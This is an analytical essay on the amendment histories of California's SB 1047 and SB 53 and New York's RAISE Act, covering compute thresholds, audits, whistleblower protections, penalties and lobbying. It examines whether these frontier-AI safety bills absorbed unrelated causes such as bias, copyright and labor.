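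Most of the changes before June concerned the safety rules. Wiener's March 20 amendments excused a developer whose good-faith positive safety determination turned out to be wrong. To qualify, the developer had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it complied with the other duties. The California Legislature's April 8 text mainly reworded the definition of artificial intelligence.

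The definition of a covered model took longer to settle. The first draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as those with similar benchmark performance or "similar general capability". Samuel Hammond feared that this language would let regulators apply the bill to small startups.

By March 20, Wiener had dropped the phrase about general capability. The new definition covered models trained with enough computing power to be expected to match or exceed a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It was meant to account for developers learning to get more from the same amount of computing, which could soon cause a fixed threshold to miss equally powerful models. The Senate Judiciary Committee understood this purpose but found the definition unclear, and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition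 of opponents, called the definition both too broad and too narrow, because small models could be more dangerous than large ones.

The California Legislature's June 5 text removed the comparison with other models. The bill then covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The enrolled version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), keeps both conditions. Hammond's objection therefore stopped applying almost three months before the bill passed.

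The other vague phrase stayed in the bill to the end. In February, the list of critical harms ended with "other threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the rest. This became "other grave threats" by June 5 and "other grave harms" in the June committee amendments, and that wording remains in the enrolled text. The word "grave" makes it slightly harder to argue that the phrase covers misinformation. But both the first and the final text require the act to be liberally construed "to effectuate its purposes", which would have supported a broad reading. Still, the dangers listed in the bill's findings are weapons of mass destruction and weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities, and a judge would have had to extend the phrase from those to a misleading political image.

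### June: stricter safety duties

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May and sent it to the Assembly. The amendments in the June 18 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were almost entirely about catastrophic risk, even though the committee handles consumer legislation and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote that session's bill on automated decisions.

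The largest change was to remove the "limited duty exemption", the new name for the positive safety determination. A developer that declared its own model safe could claim the exemption and avoid most of the bill's requirements. The Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had complained that the exemption was impossible to use properly because a developer had to judge a model before training it but could not test the model until it existed. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and abolished it. This made the bill stricter, since every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks.

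The committee also made independent audits compulsory. From January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model. Earlier versions mentioned third-party audits only "as appropriate" and set up an optional scheme to accredit auditors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had asked in April for either compulsory independent audits or audits by the Frontier Model Division, saying that technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The institute already supported the bill because of catastrophic risk, so the demand did not come from a new ally with a different cause.

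A new five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise the Division, which would move from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency. The governor would appoint three members, one each from industry, universities and the open-source community, and each house of the legislature would appoint one. The committee wanted this oversight because it was giving the Division more power, including the authority, starting in 2027, to change the bill's computing thresholds.

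The committee had technical reasons for wanting flexible thresholds. With better data and designs, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless and waste the Division's time. The fine-tuning threshold was a bigger problem. Under the proposed text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy unless someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the main threshold. But much less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The committee cited a leak, which it warned might be unreliable, that put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning starts to have an effect at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as much.

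The bill limited this power. The Division's thresholds had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. The Division also could not change the $100 million cost test. These limits would have made it hard to justify the special threshold for AI tutors that Dean Ball imagined, although officials could still have tried.

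Other amendments closed loopholes. Under the earlier wording, a developer could have copied its model to different hardware and claimed the copy was an exempt "derivative". Another exemption applied to harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The committee worried that this might exclude stabbings by a robot, since its maker could have used a knife directly. It replaced this exemption with a narrower one for publicly accessible information. It also added mass casualties to the definitions of harm from cyberattacks and from autonomous crimes, which had previously counted only financial damage of at least $500 million.

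Some amendments loosened the bill. The committee dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut down copies controlled by other people, which addressed complaints from the open-source community. It also limited the autonomous crimes that counted as critical harm to serious or violent felonies. Overall, though, the amendments strengthened the bill, and none introduced a new subject.

The June text had already dropped one of the bundled provisions, the Division's duty to monitor AI markets, which was still in the bill on April 8. It kept the pricing duty and the exception for discounts.

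### Two late additions

The best evidence that the bill picked up extra subjects comes from two provisions added after the committee's June analysis. Neither is large, but both meet the test.

The first draft's whistleblower provisions protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's safety rules. The enrolled text also protects reports to the state's labor commissioner, and covers an employee who believes that any AI model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no one has broken a law. Those changes count as strengthening because they help the state learn about catastrophic risks. But the enrolled text also requires developers to set up an internal channel through which employees can anonymously report violations of the safety rules "or any other law". An employee could use it to report copyright infringement or biased hiring. That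 use doesn't depend on the bill's definition of critical harm, so to that extent the channel is accretion.

The clause would have had a modest practical effect, because it created a way to tell the company about violations of existing rules but no new rule on copyright or hiring. The bill's specific ban on retaliation covered reports to the state about safety, although the internal channel also had to include protection against retaliation. The June analysis records Wiener's promise to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand whistleblower protections. The committee approved the bill on July 2. The broad phrase may simply result from drafting a general reporting system.

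The other addition concerns CalCompute. The February draft called for consultants from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector to plan it. The enrolled text replaces them with a 14-member consortium drawn from a wider range of groups, including labor organizations, ethicists and consumer rights advocates. The consortium must recommend "equitable pathways" to strengthen the technology workforce, a phrase that the Illinois bill SB3312 later repeated, and ways to give priority to existing public employees. The seats for labor and consumer advocates were new, but the first draft had already called for an analysis of workforce training and of how to keep technology workers in public jobs.

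This is the closest match in the bill's history to what the coalition argument predicts. The California council of the Service Employees International Union, which has many members in public jobs, was on the list of supporters in June but not in April. The later text then gave labor organizations a role and favored public employees. However, the Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested in April that Wiener protect CalCompute from takeover by large technology companies, and the Future of Life Institute had made a similar point about private donations. Adding public-interest groups to the consortium would also have served that purpose. In either case, the consortium could only make recommendations about a cluster the legislature had not yet funded, and AI developers gained no new duties.

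Privacy groups may also have had some influence. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy were listed as supporting the bill only if legislators amended it. A later clause allows operators of computing clusters to limit the personal information they collect when checking customers' identities. Although this clause is about privacy, it slightly narrows the bill because it only softens a duty that SB 1047 itself created.

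### August: the cuts

Wiener announced the last major set of amendments in mid-August. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another of the bill's co-sponsors. Calvin therefore had reason to present the changes as sensible compromises, but the main ones he describes appear in the enrolled text.

The pricing duty disappeared at this stage. Calvin attributed its removal to "feedback from startups and larger companies about unintended consequences" of the wording, but did not describe the consequences. The duty was meant to help startups, though some of them evidently did not want it. The next version on LegiScan's list, dated August 19, is almost certainly the first without the duty. The enrolled bill's numbering still skips section 22605, where the duty used to be.

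The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, because of worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The existing Government Operations Agency took over its most important tasks, which were updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. This answered part of Ball's argument, since an agency with plenty of other work has less reason to look for more. But the Board of Frontier Models remained and grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The agency needed the Board's approval to put its regulations or guidance into effect. Some officials would therefore still have focused mainly on frontier models, although the bill required them to have expertise closely tied to catastrophic risk.

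Several amendments made the law less threatening to developers:

- Developers would no longer certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They would send statements of compliance to the attorney general, and the bill would create no new criminal liability.
- "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance". A duty to give assurance is about the result, namely that the model will not pose an unreasonable risk. A duty of care is about whether the developer behaved as a reasonable person would, which is the usual standard when someone sues over an accident.
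- A person who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model would not count as its developer. No agency could change this figure.
- The state could seek civil penalties from developers for safety violations only if these caused actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum was now 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations, instead of the same shares of the whole development cost excluding labor.

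The $10 million floor also limited the agency's power to set fine-tuning thresholds, which had worried Ball. A small company that spent less than $10 million adapting a frontier model for schools would have had no duties as a developer, whatever threshold the agency chose.

A few of the changes made the bill stricter. The earlier version required developers to send their safety protocols and audit reports to the Division. The amended version required developers to publish them, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and public safety. It also let the state seek penalties from auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations.

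Under the final text, audits would take place every year and begin in 2026, instead of 2028 as in the June version. But developers would no longer need an auditor's certificate before using or releasing a model. A bad report would embarrass the developer and might help the attorney general bring a case, but it would not automatically keep the model off the market.

### The search for bias, copyright and consumer rules

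The introduced, April 8 and enrolled texts contain no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, obtain permission for copyrighted training data or disclose that data. The Senate and Assembly committee analyses list no such duties in their summaries of the bill as of March and June. Legislators could have added one in July and removed it in August, but Calvin's overview, which is detailed enough to cover the reporting rules for contractors, mentions no such duty.

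Apart from the pricing duty, the closest provision to consumer protection is a late clause that prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about their safety protocols in ways that violate other state law. This could have helped customers who relied on a company's promises, but it covers only statements about the documents that the bill required in order to prevent critical harm. Another late provision voids contract terms that shift a developer's liability to its users, but it applies only to liability for breaking the safety law.

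The actors' union SAG-AFTRA did not get a clause on digital replicas. The word "deepfakes" appears near the top of both the first and final texts, but only in an official summary of existing law. A keyword search for it would therefore return a false match, as would a search for "discrimination", which appears in the pricing section.

Legislators knew about these other subjects. Both committee analyses quote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* at length, including its call for protection against algorithmic discrimination. They also quote the principles of TechEquity, an advocacy group concerned with access to jobs, housing and healthcare. The Senate analysis lists separate bills on automated decisions and on the disclosure of training data. Bauer-Kahan was interested in bias rules and had influence over SB 1047, but her committee's amendments left bias to her own bill.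 This is some evidence against the coalition argument's assumption that groups with other concerns need a place in the safety bill.

### Newsom's veto

In a passage of his veto message that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later quoted in its analysis of SB 53, Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, while ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

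Extending the bill to smaller models would have strengthened it without widening it, since developers would still have had to prevent the same catastrophes. Newsom's remark about critical decisions and sensitive data is more significant, because those are the concerns of laws like Colorado's. In that sense, the veto did create pressure to widen the next bill, since a legislator who wanted Newsom's signature could reasonably have concluded that the bill should cover such decisions as well.

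The pressure may have been weak. Newsom's main points were already in the Chamber of Commerce's letters against the bill. In April, the Chamber wrote that small models could be riskier than large ones, and in June it wrote that SB 1047 regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The Chamber was trying to stop or weaken the bill, and there is no sign that it wanted Wiener to add bias rules. Newsom's message can also be read as a case for replacing rules on large models with rules on dangerous uses, rather than for putting both in one law.

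Newsom's complaint that the bill overlooked smaller models was also partly a result of earlier concessions. Critics had called the test of similar performance vague, but the $100 million minimum that replaced it excluded models that cost less to train.

The veto came too late to change the text of SB 1047, so it could only influence Wiener's next proposal. That bill, SB 53, did not take up the suggestion about critical decisions.

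## SB 53: a bill that grew within its subject and was then cut

Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a placeholder. It stated only that the legislature intended to create safeguards for frontier models and "build state capacity for the use of AI", and that the law might draw on the findings of a working group Governor Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047. In the later drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), legislators added most of the safety duties in July and then removed or relaxed many of them in September.

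### The first real draft

Wiener first filled the placeholder with two provisions from SB 1047. One protected employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The other created a consortium to plan CalCompute. Some safety advocates were disappointed that the bill had no reporting or auditing duties, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before Wiener added any such duties.

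It makes more sense to treat the first version of SB 53 with actual rules as the first draft. The earlier placeholder had no operative clauses, and it had already announced both subjects, safeguards and state capacity. On this reading, CalCompute is bundling, as it was in SB 1047. Critics who insist on a literal reading can still call it accretion, because neither provision was in the bill as introduced.

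### July: new duties, same harm

The working group published its report in June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The report recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks, that the state collect incident reports, and that whistleblower protection extend to dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law. It also favored independent evaluation of companies' claims. It compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that these recommendations mostly matched what Newsom had just vetoed, although the report said little about legal liability.

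On July 9, Wiener announced amendments based on the report, according to a press release from Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's co-sponsors. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, publish a risk report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The draft left the size of the penalties blank.

A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments, which it said would strengthen the bill. Developers would have to:

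- hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow;
- set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and disclose when a model reached one;
- disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, though they did not have to be able to;
- alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

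The committee also filled in the penalties, from at most $10,000 for a minor, unknowing violation to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. In one change that favored industry, it exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less, to spare startups.

Apart from that exemption, which narrows the bill, the July changes strengthen it. The new clauses protect the public from the kind of catastrophe that the whistleblower provision already covered, and most would have no effect without the definition of catastrophic risk. The amendments turned SB 53 from a short whistleblower bill into a set of disclosure rules that were far more demanding for developers, but they added no requirements on bias, copyright or jobs.

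### September: the cuts

The cuts came in two rounds. California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025) records that a committee passed the bill with amendments on August 29, that these entered the text on September 2, and that the Assembly amended the bill again on September 5. The second round was so extensive that the bill had to return to the privacy committee. That committee's later list of cuts combines both rounds, so not every cut on it dates from September 5. The September 2 text had already removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold.

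| Provision | After the July committee amendments | Final text | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | September 2 |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million, with smaller companies exempt | $500 million, with lighter duties for smaller frontier developers | September 2 and 5 |
| Updates to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general could make them by regulation | Department of Technology recommends them to the legislature each year | September 5 |
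| Cyberattacks that count toward catastrophic risk | Model conducts the attack or assists in it | Model acts without meaningful human oversight | September 5 |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | September 5 |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence | September 5 |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | September 5 |
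| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million for any violation | September 5 |

Without audits, the state has to rely on whistleblowers and incident reports to learn that a company has broken its own safety rules. Transformer described the result as more "trust" than "verify", a play on the working group's motto, "trust but verify".

On September 2, the bill exempted every company with revenue of $500 million or less. Three days later, legislators restored some duties for exempted companies that train frontier models. These companies must publish a basic report on each new model, report incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. However, the clause on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot use it against a smaller company that fails to publish a report.

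The power removed from the attorney general would have let officials decide which companies the law covered without a vote of the legislature, which was the kind of power Dean Ball had worried about in SB 1047. But the attorney general could have included only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and would have had to ask the legislature for a new law if smaller companies turned out to be dangerous.

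Legislators also merged the separate definition of "dangerous capability" into that of "catastrophic risk", which changed what counts as a catastrophic risk. Under the July wording, a billion-dollar cyberattack could qualify if a model had only assisted a human hacker, but the final text requires the model itself to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. The July text also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the final text keeps only "single incident". A long series of linked frauds might have qualified before but probably would not now. This change also moved the definition further from slow harms such as biased lending, which could have been a "course of conduct" but never matched any of the listed capabilities.

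New exemptions narrowed the definition further. It no longer covers information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, or harm from a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for falling share prices was also new. Developers gained a defense for false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

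The cuts to incident reporting mean the state will receive fewer early warnings. Developers no longer have to report that a model has reached a dangerous capability for the first time, or that they lost control of a model and it damaged only property. They have to report a model that deceives them only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. The whistleblower rules still use a broader list of incidents, which includes property damage and covers a frontier developer's smaller models.

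The new penalties are lower for the worst violations but higher for the least serious. Before September 5, a developer that unknowingly filed a document late faced a fine of at most $10,000, and had 30 days to correct a first mistake before paying anything. The final text has no grace period and sets fines by severity, up to $1 million for any violation.

### Who asked for the changes

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not say which opponent's concerns led to each cut. At the committee's September 11 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode said the last round came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Newsom's office therefore helped shape the final text, but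 neither speaker said which cuts it wanted.

Opponents' letters suggest where some of the changes came from:

- **Simpler disclosures.** The Chamber of Progress had complained that detailed reports would reveal business secrets and weaknesses in models. The final text asks large developers for summaries of their risk assessments. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thanked Wiener for this change.
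- **Compliance through federal rules.** On August 11, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The September 5 text grants a small part of this. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only for incident reporting.
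- **The higher revenue threshold.** The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the law to depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on the size of its developer. They quoted the working group, which had itself warned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics. If they influenced this change, they did not get what they asked for.

No one is on record asking for the audits to be removed, and removing them went against the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. No one is on record asking for the remaining cuts either, although the Chamber of Progress had called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and too broad.

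The opponents who testified on September 11 still wanted amendments, but the committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 on September 13, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

SB 53's safety provisions shrank under pressure from companies that wanted lighter rules and from negotiations with the governor's office. Anton Leicht predicts that safety provisions will shrink as bills take on more popular causes, but no other cause replaced the provisions cut from SB 53.

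### Bias, copyright, labor and consumers in the final law

SB 53 as enacted does not require anyone to prevent algorithmic discrimination, or to pay for, license or disclose copyrighted training data. The official summary opens by describing an existing California law on training data, which SB 53 did not change. The bill also does not require operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, although a floor analysis of the September 2 text by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that they must. That sentence is probably left over from SB 1047.

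SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", which could include copyrights. But copying books to train a model would not count as a catastrophic risk, because the company, not the model, decides to copy them. The model itself would have to do something like commit theft without meaningful human oversight and cause over $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

The law's labor provisions mainly protect workers who report catastrophic risks, and the September cuts left fewer workers covered. Contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members lost protection, including outside experts hired to test models for dangers. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's internal channel for reporting violations of "any other law". By July, the bill also prohibited contracts that stop employees from making reports protected by California's ordinary whistleblower statute. That clause, which remains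 in the law, could help a safety researcher who discovered illegal discrimination at work, so it is a minor case of accretion, although it adds little to the existing statute.

The basic report that every frontier developer must publish is another marginal case. Legislators added it on September 5, and it covers facts such as how to contact the company and which languages the model supports. It resembles ordinary product information for customers and would work just as well without the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the strict test, it counts as accretion, though as a consumer rule it is very mild. It also places little burden on companies, because they can include the information in the documents they already publish about new models.

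The committee knew that the bill could have covered much more. Its September analysis lists bias, copyright infringement and job losses among the risks of general-purpose AI, and notes that these have already caused real harm, while loss of control is still debated. Yet the bill addresses debated risks such as loss of control rather than these established harms. Its supporters included the state labor federation, the service employees' union, and groups concerned with privacy, children's media and access to technology. If such allies demand their own clauses in return for support, as the coalition argument assumes, they got almost nothing in the duties that SB 53 puts on developers. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, but called this "a little bit different than this bill".

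### CalCompute survives

Legislators cut the safety duties but left CalCompute unchanged. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California Action again co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that CalCompute was popular and that Stanford had about 300 of the specialized chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called CalCompute "the one piece that we should all agree on" and hoped that more competition would make AI fairer.

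The enacted law creates a consortium like the one in SB 1047, but does not build the cluster itself. The consortium, which again has seats for labor and consumer advocates, must write a plan by January 1, 2027, and then dissolve. It depends on funding from the legislature. State officials expected it to cost about $2.5 million, according to a later floor analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

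### Is the law now too weak?

After SB 53 became law, ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the memo *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It called the law a good first step toward transparency, but found four things missing:

1. **Verification.** No one regularly checks whether companies keep their promises.
2. **Standards.** A company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks, or abandon a promise by publishing a new version.
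3. **Flexibility.** No agency can update the rules. ARI thought that California could pass a new law if necessary, but that Congress might take years.
4. **Emergency powers.** Officials have no special authority to act if a catastrophe is imminent.

Before SB 53 passed, its supporters defended its modest approach. Anthropic wrote to legislators that, without such a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Wiener described SB 53 as "light touch" and warned that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction could do more damage to innovation.

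These are good reasons to have the law, but they do not answer ARI's complaint about verification. The law partly addresses the complaint about standards, because a large developer must follow its own framework and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company that has promised not to release a dangerous model would therefore break the law by releasing it. But ARI is right that a company can choose to promise very little.

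ARI wants an agency that can change which models and incidents the law covers, which is close to what Ball feared. California gave its agencies little of this power, and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services rather than to a new office just for frontier models.

### What the annual review can change

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult universities, industry and the open-source community, and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. Its assignment does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department could suggest that the law cover more companies or models but is not asked to propose new kinds of harm.

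The legislature also wrote in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. Extending the existing duties to those companies would strengthen the law. The department's recommendations have no legal force, so legislators would have to pass a new bill to adopt them.

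## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: rewriting toward California's text, with additions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19. On March 27, 2026, she signed a chapter amendment that replaced its entire text, mostly with California's. The rewrite was a chance to bring in other causes, but the new text has no rules on bias or copyright and no general consumer protections. Its main additions, found in neither SB 53 nor the old RAISE Act, are a registration scheme and a state office to run it.

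Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also builds on California's text and adds compulsory audits.

### Three prints before the vote

New York reprints a bill each time a committee or sponsor amends it, and adds a letter to its number. The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated March 27, 2025, barred large developers from using or releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that acted with little human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

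Large developers also had to publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, or 15% for later violations.

The New York State Senate's second print, marked A, replaced those percentages with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million but kept the audits and the employee protections. The third print, marked B, dropped both. It also dropped a clause that let courts look past a company's corporate structure to collect penalties, and a duty to write a safety protocol before training a first frontier model.

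The B print also narrowed developers' responsibility for what other people do with their models. Under the earlier prints, a developer was responsible if it had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the B print, its activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the other person's conduct had to be foreseeable and preventable. A new sentence ruled out private lawsuits under the act.

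The legislature passed the B print, but some published accounts get this wrong. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists the audits and employee protections among the provisions that Hochul's amendment removed. The law firm seems to have worked from the A print, because it also describes a $5 million test for large developers that the B print had deleted. A footnote in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* names the A print as the version that passed. But the chapter amendment and the sponsor's press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), both identify the act as S. 6953-B. The mistake matters because it attributes to the governor cuts that the legislature had already made.

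The act signed in December has the same text as the bill passed in June. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, points out that the statute "as literally enacted" still used computing costs to decide which developers it covered. It was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Eight days after that date, Hochul signed the amendment postponing the act's start to January 1, 2027, so the stricter act may have been in force, on paper, for about a week.

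### Hochul's opening offer

In early December 2025, two people who had seen Governor Hochul's proposed changes to the RAISE Act told the journalist Issie Lapowsky that she wanted to replace the whole bill with SB 53, almost word for word (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill otherwise. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and signing the rewritten bill, since SB 53 already bound the same companies in California. The rewritten bill would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations too.

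One of the sources suspected that Hochul had been scared by a super PAC funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC had just released an advertisement attacking the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. The sources also said that her proposal went further than the local industry group, Tech:NYC, had asked, and that Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's.

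Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memo. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity". In the quoted passage, she did not ask for the bill to cover other kinds of harm, whereas Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had mentioned critical decisions and sensitive data.

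The legislators did win some changes to her offer, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and must do so once they reasonably believe that one has occurred.
- A developer's safety framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" risks. California's law asks how it "approaches" them.
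- A new state office oversees the law and has more authority than any California agency has under SB 53.

They also raised the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million, from $1 million in Hochul's offer. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". These gains all concern how strictly the law treats frontier developers. In the published accounts of the talks, nobody asked for a clause on hiring, copyright or jobs in return for supporting the deal.

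### What the amendment removed and added

According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, and it passed the second chamber on March 11. The table compares the Senate's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), with the text it replaced.

| Provision | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Chapter amendment, March 2026 | Type |
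|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition, but large developers must follow their own published frameworks | Narrowing |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Narrowing |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek an injunction | Penalties only | Narrowing |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Mainly narrowing |
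| Models trained from a larger model's output | Count as frontier models if they cost over $5 million | No separate rule | Narrowing |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Narrowing |
| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty | Narrowing |
| Casualty threshold | 100 or more | More than 50 | Strengthening |
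| Risks from models used internally | No regular report | Summary to the state about every three months | Strengthening |
| Basic report on each new model | None | Every frontier developer must publish one | Accretion, small |
| Ownership | No disclosure | Large developers must name their main owners | Accretion, borderline |
| Cost of oversight | No charge to developers | Large developers share it | Strengthening |
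| Regulator | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules | Strengthening |

The amendment's largest change is to remove the ban on dangerous releases. Under the December act, the attorney general could have argued in court that a model was too dangerous to release, regardless of what the developer had written in its own documents. Under the amendment, the attorney general must show that the developer broke its own framework, hid something or failed to file a document. A developer that promises little is therefore much safer from prosecution, the same weakness ARI had found in SB 53.

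The new definition of a large developer changes which companies have the heaviest duties. A startup that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training but sells little would have had to follow the full December rules. Now it only has to publish a basic report on each model and report incidents. As in California, the attorney general cannot fine it for failing to do so. A company with high revenue that trains a frontier model for less than $100 million now has duties it would not have had before.

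One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook" by dropping the rule on knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The rule's supporters had the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. But the New York State Senate's B print would have covered such a company only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a developer that had only copied a large model cheaply would probably not have been covered.

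The amendment's definition of catastrophic risk, copied from SB 53, is narrower than the old "critical harm" in some respects. The December act covered almost any crime a model might commit on its own, if the crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence and the damage was large enough. The amendment covers only cyberattacks and conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft, and the harm must come from a single incident. But it also covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, which the old definition did not mention separately.

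### Registration and the clause test

The ownership rule is the most unusual addition. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names and addresses and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. If the company or its parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that SB 53 has no equivalent.

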